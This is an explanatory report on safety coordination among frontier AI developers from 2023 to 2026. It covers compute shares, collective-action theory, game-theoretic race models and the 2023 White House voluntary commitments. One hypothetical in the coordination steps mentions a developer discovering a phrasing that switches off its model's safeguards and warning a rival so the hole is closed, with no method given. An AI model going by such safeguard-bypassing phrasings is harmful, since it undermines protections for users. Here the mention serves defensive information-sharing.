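# Safety coordination among frontier AI developers, 2023–2026

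## The developers, the kinds of coordination and the claim at issue

Frontier AI developers are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. They coordinate on safety when they tie their safety measures to those of their rivals or carry out such measures together. Only a handful of companies are frontier developers in late 2026, and a common argument is that so few can agree on safety more easily than many could. Between 2023 and December 2026, these companies made public promises side by side, founded an industry body (the Frontier Model Forum), tested some of one another's models and, towards the end, discussed slowing down together. They also kept competing to release stronger models.

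### Who the developers are

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use, so which models qualify changes over time. Lawmakers wanted a firmer definition and based theirs on the amount of computation used in training. EU law sets the threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while California and New York set it at 10²⁶.

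Five American developers lead in computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much each had at the end of 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip. The table gives these estimates and each developer's share of the five-company total, calculated from them.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
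|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The edge of the list is blurry. Amazon and Microsoft also build models, and outsiders know little about the scale of that work.

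The cost of developing frontier models keeps the group of developers small. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. An older Epoch AI paper, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, forecast that the largest single training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 went into the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A newcomer has to fund that work too, unless it can learn the results from someone else.

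The five also rent computing power from one another. Anthropic rents chips from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of one xAI data centre and part of a second for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A developer that rents computing power to another has at least a rough idea of how much the other has, which is more than rivals in most industries know about each other.

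The Chinese developers, among them Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models), Z.ai and DeepSeek, are behind the five. They mostly publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each such model's lag from the first day a public proprietary model reached its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found on its own index that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the open-weight lag in cyberattack and defence skills at six to seven months. All of these figures compare public models, so any more advanced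 models that the leading companies keep in-house make the real gap longer.

### The small-group argument

A company that wants an agreement on safety has to find its rivals, watch what they do and trust them to keep doing it. This is easier among five companies, which form ten pairs, than among fifty, which would form 1,225. With five, each company knows who the others are, none can release a major model unnoticed, and each expects to face the same four rivals next year, so a reputation for breaking deals would do it some harm.

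Versions of this argument appear in the literature on AI policy, usually with a regulator as the monitor. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that AI safety researchers have argued that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists the small number of developers among the conditions that favour oversight in which a company must make a structured argument that its system is safe. Government monitoring of five firms differs from monitoring among the firms themselves, because an inspector can have legal powers, while rivals have to show each other information they would rather keep secret.

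The idea comes from economics. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) disputed the assumption that people with a common interest will act on it. He studied collective goods, which everyone in a group enjoys once anyone has provided them. In a large group, each member gets so little of the benefit that contributing isn't worthwhile, so nobody contributes unless they are forced to or rewarded for it. Small groups can do better at providing these goods.

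Under Olson's condition, a member of a group will pay for a shared good alone if F × V > C, where V is the good's value to the whole group, F is the member's fraction of that value and C is the good's cost. Suppose a safety measure costs 30 and is worth 100 to five firms together. If the five benefit equally, each gets 20, and none of them will pay 30 for it alone. If one firm is big enough to get 40 of the 100, it will pay the full cost, and the other four will benefit without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The big firm will still buy less safety than would be best for the group. Suppose a further measure would cost another 30 and add 60 to the group's benefit. The big firm would get only 24 of that, so it won't pay, even though the five together would gain 30 after the cost.

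So Olson argues that even small groups ordinarily do too little, which makes his work weaker support for the small-group claim than a one-line summary would suggest.

Five developers may also not be a small group in Olson's sense. He sorted groups by how much each member matters, which depends only partly on the number of members. He thought the outcome was indeterminate when no member gains enough to provide the shared benefit alone but each member's contribution is still noticeable to the rest. On whether a member would keep contributing for fear that the others would otherwise stop, Olson wrote, "He might; or he might not." If a developer's gain from a common safety measure is proportional to its computing power, which is a crude assumption, then OpenAI gets 28% of the benefit, and any measure that costs more than 28% of its value to the five falls into this indeterminate range. A developer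 can warn the others about a newly found flaw at almost no expense and without an agreement, but an expensive measure requires bargaining. Bargaining becomes harder as the number of parties rises, so five developers have a real advantage over fifty in agreeing on expensive measures.

How easily a group can cooperate depends largely on the kind of good it wants. Olson called a good inclusive if outsiders who share it take little or nothing from those who secured it, as when firms lobby for a lower tax. A price held up by a cartel is an exclusive good. Customers can go to any firm that refuses to restrict its output, so a single holdout can capture the gain, and the deal fails unless nearly every firm joins. AI safety includes both kinds of good. A method for detecting deception in a model works just as well if a rival also uses it. Holding back a powerful model for six months is much closer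 to the cartel case, because developers that don't hold back gain the customers, and competition authorities may also see the resemblance. Olson's logic therefore suggests that five developers would share safety research and warnings fairly readily but find it very hard to agree on pace.

### Close rivals and outsiders

Few firms can also mean close rivals, and a close race for a huge prize discourages caution. *Certified Safe* (2024) attributes this mainly to the expected reward for reaching economically valuable general AI first, which leads firms to skimp on safety measures and release products before vetting them properly. It also argues that more developers make the problem worse, so it does not fully reverse the small-group claim, but it implies that having few developers helps little while the prize stays the same size. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*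 (2025) warns of a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because its rivals might, and proposes joint safety research as one way out. The hopeful counterpart is a race to the top, in which developers copy each other's safety measures or compete on them. Economists and others have built formal models of such races since 2013. A recent one, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), has two firms that both lose all future profit if disaster strikes.

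Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a public share sale gives some idea of the competitive pressure. In Mowshowitz's reading (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to improve AI, and that the whole industry would have to act at once to do most of what slowing down requires.

A further difficulty, which *Certified Safe* also raises, is that developers collect most of the reward when things go well, while the harm from a failure falls largely on other people. In Olson's terms, the V that the five firms care about leaves out much of the value of safety to everyone else. The firms could coordinate perfectly in their own interest and still provide much less safety than the public would want. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* takes the worry about competition to its conclusion and finds a monopoly by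 one responsible developer preferable to breakneck competition. That leaves open who would choose the developer.

By Raschka's figure, if the five American companies paused for more than 93 days and Chinese developers kept up their pace, a model as good as the best American one would be free to download before the pause ended. An agreement among the five would also not cover most of the world's AI chips, because they probably used less than half of them at the end of 2025. Much of the spending goes on finding out what works, so Epoch AI argues that a competitor that learns this from frontier developers could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost.

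But a follower that relies on the leaders' discoveries may stall when the leaders stop. Chinese companies also owned only about 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, so they might struggle to take the lead even if they could close the gap. The central question is how far the followers depend on the leaders. It can't be answered by measuring the lag, because the leaders have never stopped for long enough for anyone to see what would happen.

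### How one developer handles a dangerous model

Most of the coordination since 2023 has concerned a routine that each company runs for itself. For example, a hypothetical company called Alder might publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Under this framework, once a model can give a person with ordinary scientific training substantial help in making a known pathogen, Alder must protect the model's parameters from theft and block requests for such help. The level of ability that triggers these stronger safeguards is called a capability threshold.

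After finishing a new model and before releasing it, Alder does pre-deployment testing to check whether the model has crossed the threshold. Alder's own staff, an outside body such as a government institute, or both may run the tests. On release day, Alder publishes a system card (some companies say "model card") that reports the tests and the safeguards.

In the simplest version, Alder sets the threshold, runs the test, judges the result and reports on itself. A company in a hurry can lower its standards at any of those steps without breaking anyone else's rule. It can set the threshold high, cut testing from three weeks to three days, or publish the system card a month after the model.

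### Six steps of coordination

Developers can involve each other in this routine to very different degrees. The steps below are ordered from least to most involvement, using Alder and a competitor, Birch, which is also fictional, as the example.

1. Talking. Safety staff from Alder and Birch have dinner every three months and describe what worries them. Nobody leaves with anything to do.
2. Parallel promises. On the same day both companies announce that they will test every new model for help with biological weapons. These are voluntary commitments, public promises that no law obliges them to keep, and either company could keep its own if the other broke faith.
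3. Sharing information. Alder discovers a form of words that switches off its model's safeguards. It tells Birch that afternoon, and Birch finds the same hole in its own model and closes it.
4. Testing each other's models. Birch lets Alder's testers loose on a model for two weeks, and Alder publishes what they find, including the embarrassing parts. Such a test by a rival is a cross-evaluation.
5. Restraint conditional on rivals. Alder will hold back a model that can break into hospital networks for as long as Birch holds back its equivalent. If Birch releases, Alder is free to. A term like this in a safety policy is a competitor-contingent clause, and it can also work downwards, by letting Alder drop a safeguard that Birch never had.
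6. Restraint that outsiders can verify. Both companies agree to train nothing above a certain size for six months, and inspectors with access to the data centres confirm that neither has. The inspectors might work for a government or for a standards body, an organisation that writes common rules for an industry and may check compliance.

At higher steps, each company stakes more on its rival's conduct and has more need to see what the rival is doing. Higher steps are not always more useful, since the warning in step 3 could prevent more harm than a conditional promise about a model that nobody was about to release. The small-group argument is most interesting at steps 5 and 6, because almost any number of companies can manage simpler coordination, such as issuing a press release on the same day.

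### Would it have happened anyway?

Suppose a developer promises in 2023 to test its models for help with biological weapons, and in 2026 it does so. The testing alone is only weak evidence that the promise had an effect. Coordination made a difference only if the developer changed its conduct and would not have made the same change anyway because of law or self-interest.

Alder's records from before the promise settle the first part. If the company was already running these tests in 2022, the promise described what it already did. The legal part depends on the date and place, because a safety measure that was optional in 2023 may have become a legal duty by 2026 for a company above the computing thresholds in the EU, California or New York. Self-interest is the hardest to rule out, because fixing a weakness in a model's safeguards protects both the public and the company's sales. Customers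 dislike scandals, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* acknowledges that the market, or fear of costly regulation, may give companies a profit motive for safety.

The strongest evidence therefore comes from conduct that costs a developer money. If Alder withholds a finished model while losing customers, no law requires the delay, and Alder releases the model the week after Birch breaks their agreement, then the agreement very probably caused the delay. Comparison with companies that signed nothing also helps. If one of them makes the same change in the same month as a signatory, something other than the agreement likely explains both changes. Internal documents would be better evidence than either inference, but they seldom become public except through lawsuits and leaks.

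The test, if applied strictly, can also understate the importance of a promise. Legislators sometimes copy what companies have already agreed to do. Such a promise may have mattered a great deal, even though keeping it also means obeying the law once the statute takes effect.

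## Models of safety in a technology race, 2013 to 2023

In Olson's theory of small groups, which does not include a race, a firm that pays for a shared good loses only money. A frontier developer that spends an extra month on safety testing may also lose its lead, and fear of losing it drives a race to the bottom. Much of the formal work on such races starts from a short 2013 paper and varies one of its assumptions.

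### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, which measures how fast it could go with no precautions. Capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, whatever precautions the other teams took.

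A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For companies, enmity depends more on how much of the reward goes to the winner than on hatred.

The maximum capability, µ, represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 10, teams' capabilities differ by up to ten points, so the one point a team gains by dropping all its precautions seldom changes the result. When µ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any fully careful one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model for firms, treats µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

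The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. That equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ. Lower safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, for an average loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(e × n). Adding teams reduces safety because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own lower safety, while the gain from lowering it stays the same.

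If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take more care because they will probably win anyway. Disaster then comes mainly when a weak team wins, which can happen only if all the teams are weak.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the only capability difference that matters is the gap Δ between the top two teams. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which would make winning worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3, so the second team has no reason to do so. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth more than the 0.35 it would get by letting the leader win.

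In the table's formulas, k stands for e(n − 1) + 1 and x is a team's own capability. Safety can't exceed 1.

| What teams know | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Their own only | x/k | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k; kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) if µ ≥ k |
| Everyone's | Leader: Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) if µ ≥ e |

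### Two teams, then five

When enmity is at its maximum (e = 1) and µ is 1.5, the chance of disaster with two teams that know nothing is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. With five teams, it rises to 1 − 1.5/5, or 70%. The table adds the other two cases and the same calculations for a race in which skill matters twice as much.

| What teams know | µ = 1.5, two teams | µ = 1.5, five teams | µ = 3, two teams | µ = 3, five teams |
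|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% | 0% | 40% |
| Their own only | 50% | 75% | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% | 30% | 54% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row. When capabilities are public, the danger is greater because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams picked at random. The average gap between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), so at µ = 1.5 it shrinks from 0.5 with two teams to 0.25 with five, and the leader's safety falls with it.

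Knowledge of rivals' strength has a less consistent effect on risk. At µ = 1.5, nearly all the added danger comes from teams learning their own strength, and learning about the others adds at most two percentage points. At µ = 3 with two teams, learning about the other team doubles the risk. A leader who can see a close rival takes chances, and close rivals are more common than fields in which every team is weak.

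According to the paper's abstract, more information increases the danger, but under the paper's own formulas this is not always true. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they also know each other's. The rule that more teams mean more danger also has an exception. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal (e = 0.5, µ = 6), going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%, because five teams are rarely all weak.

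### A prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can't respond to each other. Much of the argument about coordination depends on the simpler question of whether a developer would want to hold back if it knew the others were holding back.

The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show how close the two possibilities are. Two companies, here called Alder and Birch, each develop AI either safely or unsafely throughout a race. Unsafe development is faster, but a company that wins that way may suffer a setback and lose everything it has gained. With a 30% chance of a setback, the average payoffs are as follows, with Alder's listed first:

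| | Birch safe | Birch unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Alder safe | 59, 59 | 5.4, 85.1 |
| Alder unsafe | 85.1, 5.4 | 47.6, 47.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Birch is safe, Alder gets 85.1 by being unsafe and 59 by being safe. If Birch is unsafe, Alder gets 47.6 by being unsafe and 5.4 by being safe. Each company does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, so both are unsafe and get 47.6, although each would get 59 if both were safe.

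Raise the chance of a setback to 70% and change nothing else.

| | Birch safe | Birch unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Alder safe | 59, 59 | 5.4, 36.5 |
| Alder unsafe | 36.5, 5.4 | 20.4, 20.4 |

Alder now does best by matching Birch's choice, whether safe or unsafe. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Each company will develop safely if it is sure the other will, and the danger is that neither is sure. The dilemma becomes an assurance game when the chance of a setback reaches about 52%. Above 92%, safe development is best whatever the other company does.

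Reassurance that rivals will cooperate can persuade a company to do the same in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where Alder gains by cheating even when it fully trusts Birch. Two developers can therefore make identical statements about wanting to slow down if the others would, while whether they act on them depends on payoffs that outsiders can't see.

### Five conditions for cooperation

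Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, put this into one inequality. Let t be the probability that Alder gives to Birch being safe. Let a be Alder's payoff when both are safe, b when only Alder is, c when only Birch is, and d when neither is. Alder should be safe if

t × a + (1 − t) × b > t × c + (1 − t) × d.

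This holds once t passes about 40% if the chance of a setback is 70%, but no value of t is high enough if the chance is 30%. Five conditions follow, each making cooperation more likely.

- High trust: each company is more confident that the other will cooperate (a higher t).
- Shared upside: both gain more when both cooperate (a higher a).
- Low exposure: a company loses less if it cooperates and the other doesn't (a higher b).
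- Low advantage: a company gains less by exploiting the other's restraint (a lower c).
- Shared downside: both do worse when neither cooperates (a lower d).

Askell and colleagues point out that close frontrunners make the problem harder, because a small betrayal can then decide who leads.

Companies have more reason to stay safe when they race repeatedly. Suppose that Birch responds to one unsafe race by Alder by being unsafe in every later one. Even with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above, Alder then does better by staying safe if the chance of another race is at least 70%. This threat seems well suited to developers that release a new model every few months, but it works only if Birch can tell that Alder cheated. It also fails if one company expects to make a leap so large that no later race will matter.

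Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they concede that it may not, since companies that enter late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also ask why drug companies, which care just as much about getting to market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum level of safety.

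### Promises and penalties

Another line of work drops the assumption that companies calculate their best move. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which higher-earning strategies spread because others copy them. *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) model a race with many rounds in which teams either follow safety precautions or ignore them. In each round, the teams divide the income from the AI market in proportion to their speed. Teams that ignore precautions go faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their benefits. In the version for many teams, others may also discover that they ignored precautions and refuse their products.

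Suppose five teams share the market equally and one of them doubles its speed by dropping its precautions. Its share rises from a fifth to a third, and each of the other four falls to a sixth. If the other four then drop their precautions too, every team returns to a fifth, but none has precautions. Counting only that round's income, the first team gains by cheating unless the chance of discovery is above 40%.

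In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues extended this kind of race model by letting teams choose whether to enter an agreement to act safely. Teams that break the agreement face a penalty from their peers or an institution. They found that such commitments led to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario they considered for a short race. They offered this as an alternative to regulating everyone, which can also suppress worthwhile risk-taking.

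The effect of a promise depends largely on the penalty for breaking it, as the payoffs for Alder and Birch show. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise with no penalty leaves the payoffs unchanged. If Birch keeps its promise, Alder still gets 85.1 by breaking its own and only 59 by keeping it. A penalty of more than about 26 turns the dilemma into an assurance game. Above about 42, keeping the promise is best even if Birch breaks its own. If Alder has an even chance of getting away with breaking the promise, the penalties must be twice as large. If the game was an assurance game to begin with, a promise with no penalty may be enough, because it only has to raise trust above 40%.

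Askell and colleagues cite a comparison from other industries that fits this pattern. American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and researchers generally rate that programme above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent. One likely reason is that a government regulator backs the nuclear programme and can impose meaningful sanctions.

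### When information or safety research backfires

Two later models, both about rival states, qualify the 2013 results. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the race. A higher score improves a team's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee a win, and a parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how much the odds improve. With a lead of 0.2 in score, a team wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which the team with the higher score always wins.

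In this model, public knowledge of capabilities leads rivals to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut safety to get ahead if they discover they are close. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is the more dangerous condition only when decisiveness (m) exceeds 6.

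They also give an example in which secrecy caused the harm. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the United States rushed to catch up because it believed it was behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

Their model can also let the loser's precautions affect the overall danger, which suits an industry where several companies release products. The danger is then higher because each competitor gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

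*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds time to the race model. Two states learn about a technology step by step, and at each step either may wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. In this model, safety research makes each deployment less dangerous but also makes states more willing to deploy when they would otherwise have waited.

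In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states can settle on waiting to deploy it. Below about 17%, both always deploy it. Research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous, even though the technology itself would be safer. Once both states are deploying, further improvement reduces the danger. Modest safety advances are most likely to backfire where enmity is low, since bitter rivals would have deployed regardless.

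In the same model, a state far behind gives up, a state level with its rival can be somewhat cautious, and a state that is behind but can still win may gamble if it hates losing enough. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the shared risk then falls when the laggard catches up. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a close race is always the worst kind for the leader's safety. In both models, the team behind takes fewer precautions than the team in front. Players who had fallen behind in the 2026 race experiment also chose unsafe development more often.

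### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent models focus on companies again, and most of them support the claim that more firms make a race more dangerous. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), and adding firms shifts the industry's resources towards speed. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

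Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. For three companies under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by 0.0025. A company racing two others requires a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much, and nearly all of the difference comes from the fear of losing the commercial prize. The required reduction is 0.050 when two companies are racing and 0.106 when four are. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five, compared with 6% for three companies under a common rule. Gan took the 75% from a hypothetical scenario and fitted the model to it, so the figures are useful for comparing these cases but not as forecasts.

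Companies in Gan's model also respond to safety measures by speeding up. If all must raise the share of computing they use for safety from 5% to 25%, they raise the share they use for making AI more capable from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, but only to 54%.

These models differ on what happens when one company slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should respond to a convincing commitment by slowing down too. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each company keeps regardless of the outcome, where N is the number of companies. Otherwise they speed up. The condition always holds with two companies, but with five the prize must be worth more than fifteen times what each company keeps.

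Other work shows that competition doesn't always reduce safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on a model bear costs when it is unsafe, so its provider can charge more for a safer one. Competition among those businesses generally raises investment in safety. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also wait too long to learn from a rival's experiment. Both results are more convincing for everyday failures that customers notice than for an unprecedented catastrophe.

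The recent models differ most on shared danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate, and the danger starts when the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they pace themselves. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

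Suppose that both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when both race, and that safety advances half as fast as the firms can. A rough calculation from the model's formulas suggests that the pair then does better by pacing than by racing once the effective hazard exceeds 5% a year. A firm that thinks the hazard is 1% a year has no selfish reason to slow down, even if it trusts its rival completely.

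Hidden capabilities make pacing harder in this model, because a firm can build up a large lead before its rival notices. This is compatible with the 2013 warning about information, because the two models allow different uses of it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can use what they learn only to decide how much safety to give up, whereas firms that can respond to each other can also use it to detect cheating.

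*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that self-interest could lead two countries to stop developing superintelligence. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) notes that the United States and China have both sped up AI development while acknowledging that the result could be catastrophic, and builds a model in which the risk of a shared catastrophe may not deter either of them. Much depends on what a country or company expects to happen if it stops. If it expects its rival to cause the disaster anyway, it has little to gain by stopping.

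### Five predictions

These models were never meant to describe particular companies, but they imply things about conduct that the record since 2023 could contradict.

1. More close rivals mean less safety from each. When another developer joins the leading group, or the gap at the top narrows, the leaders should shorten their testing and release sooner. A developer that pulls well clear should take more time.
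2. Knowledge of rivals speeds up a close race and steadies an agreement. News that a level rival is about to release should bring a developer's own release forward, while news of a wide gap should relax it. A deal to hold back should last longer if its members can see each other's unreleased models.
3. Developers slightly behind take more risks than the leader. Thin testing and late or missing safety reports should be most common among companies that still have a chance of catching up. Companies with no such chance should drop out of the race.
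4. Shared danger produces restraint only when it looks large and close. Developers that think a disaster unlikely should keep racing, whatever they say about risk. Joint restraint should become possible after events that persuade several of them at once that a disaster would ruin them too.
5. Promises without sanctions hold while they are cheap. Developers should keep the ones that cost little, and the ones that each wants to keep as long as the others do. Where breaking a promise would win a lead, they should break it or rewrite it, most likely soon after a rival has done so.

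## The White House commitments of 2023 and how far they were kept

On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI never publicly signed.

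Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the deal meaningful because the first seven companies included most of those able to build frontier models. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Fist said similar promises about narrower AI systems would be "near impossible" to secure because many more companies can build them. This applies the small-group argument to a real case, although here a government did the organising. The White House had already met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and it held a second meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request.

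### What the companies promised

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The signatories agreed to:

1. Red-team their models, which means having staff and outside experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. (Parallel promise)
2. Work toward sharing information with other companies and governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. (Coordination)
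3. Protect the weights (parameters) of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal staff. (Parallel promise)
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws. (Parallel promise)
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images. (Mostly a parallel promise, but companies also agreed to work with their peers on a common technical framework)
6. Publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and safety tests of each significant new model. (Parallel promise)
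7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. (Parallel promise)
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer. (Parallel promise)

A company could keep six of the eight commitments even if it had no rivals. The information-sharing commitment does involve rivals, but the only definite step it requires is founding or joining a forum that develops common safety standards. The forum "can facilitate" warnings about new threats, but no member has to send one. If the fictional company Alder found a flaw in its model's safeguards, it could keep this commitment by belonging to the same forum as Birch, even if it never disclosed the flaw.

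Some researchers had worried that competition law might prevent rivals from cooperating on safety. Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the White House's support for information sharing might ease that worry. Four of the seven companies launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the White House announced the commitments, so they had almost certainly been planning it beforehand.

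### Scope, enforcement and duration

Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. As CNAS noted, this exempted any new model no better than GPT-4. If the frontier moves as the industry advances, a company that always matches the leader but never passes it would stay exempt indefinitely. This gap would matter because, in several race models, developers slightly behind the leader take the most risks.

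The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the September signatories, set the threshold for covered models at each company's own most advanced model instead of the industry frontier, which brought in companies well behind the leaders. It also added exceptions. Red-teamers had to consider the listed dangers only where relevant to a model's capabilities and use, and information sharing had to be consistent with privacy law, regulations and contractual obligations. A company could therefore cite a confidentiality clause as a reason not to share information.

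Neither version of the commitments includes penalties, deadlines or inspections. The administration promised only to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". Ee and O'Brien observed that the text does not explain how red-teaming should affect the decision to release a model, so a company could find a danger during testing and still release the model without clearly breaking its commitments.

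The companies also said little about publishing model weights, beyond agreeing to do so only intentionally and after considering the security risks. Paul Scharre of CNAS called this a "gaping hole". Meta had just published the weights of its Llama 2 models, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day.

The signatories said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House described the commitments as a first step towards binding rules.

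### The first-year reviews

In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, summarize her as finding evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, public reporting and rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

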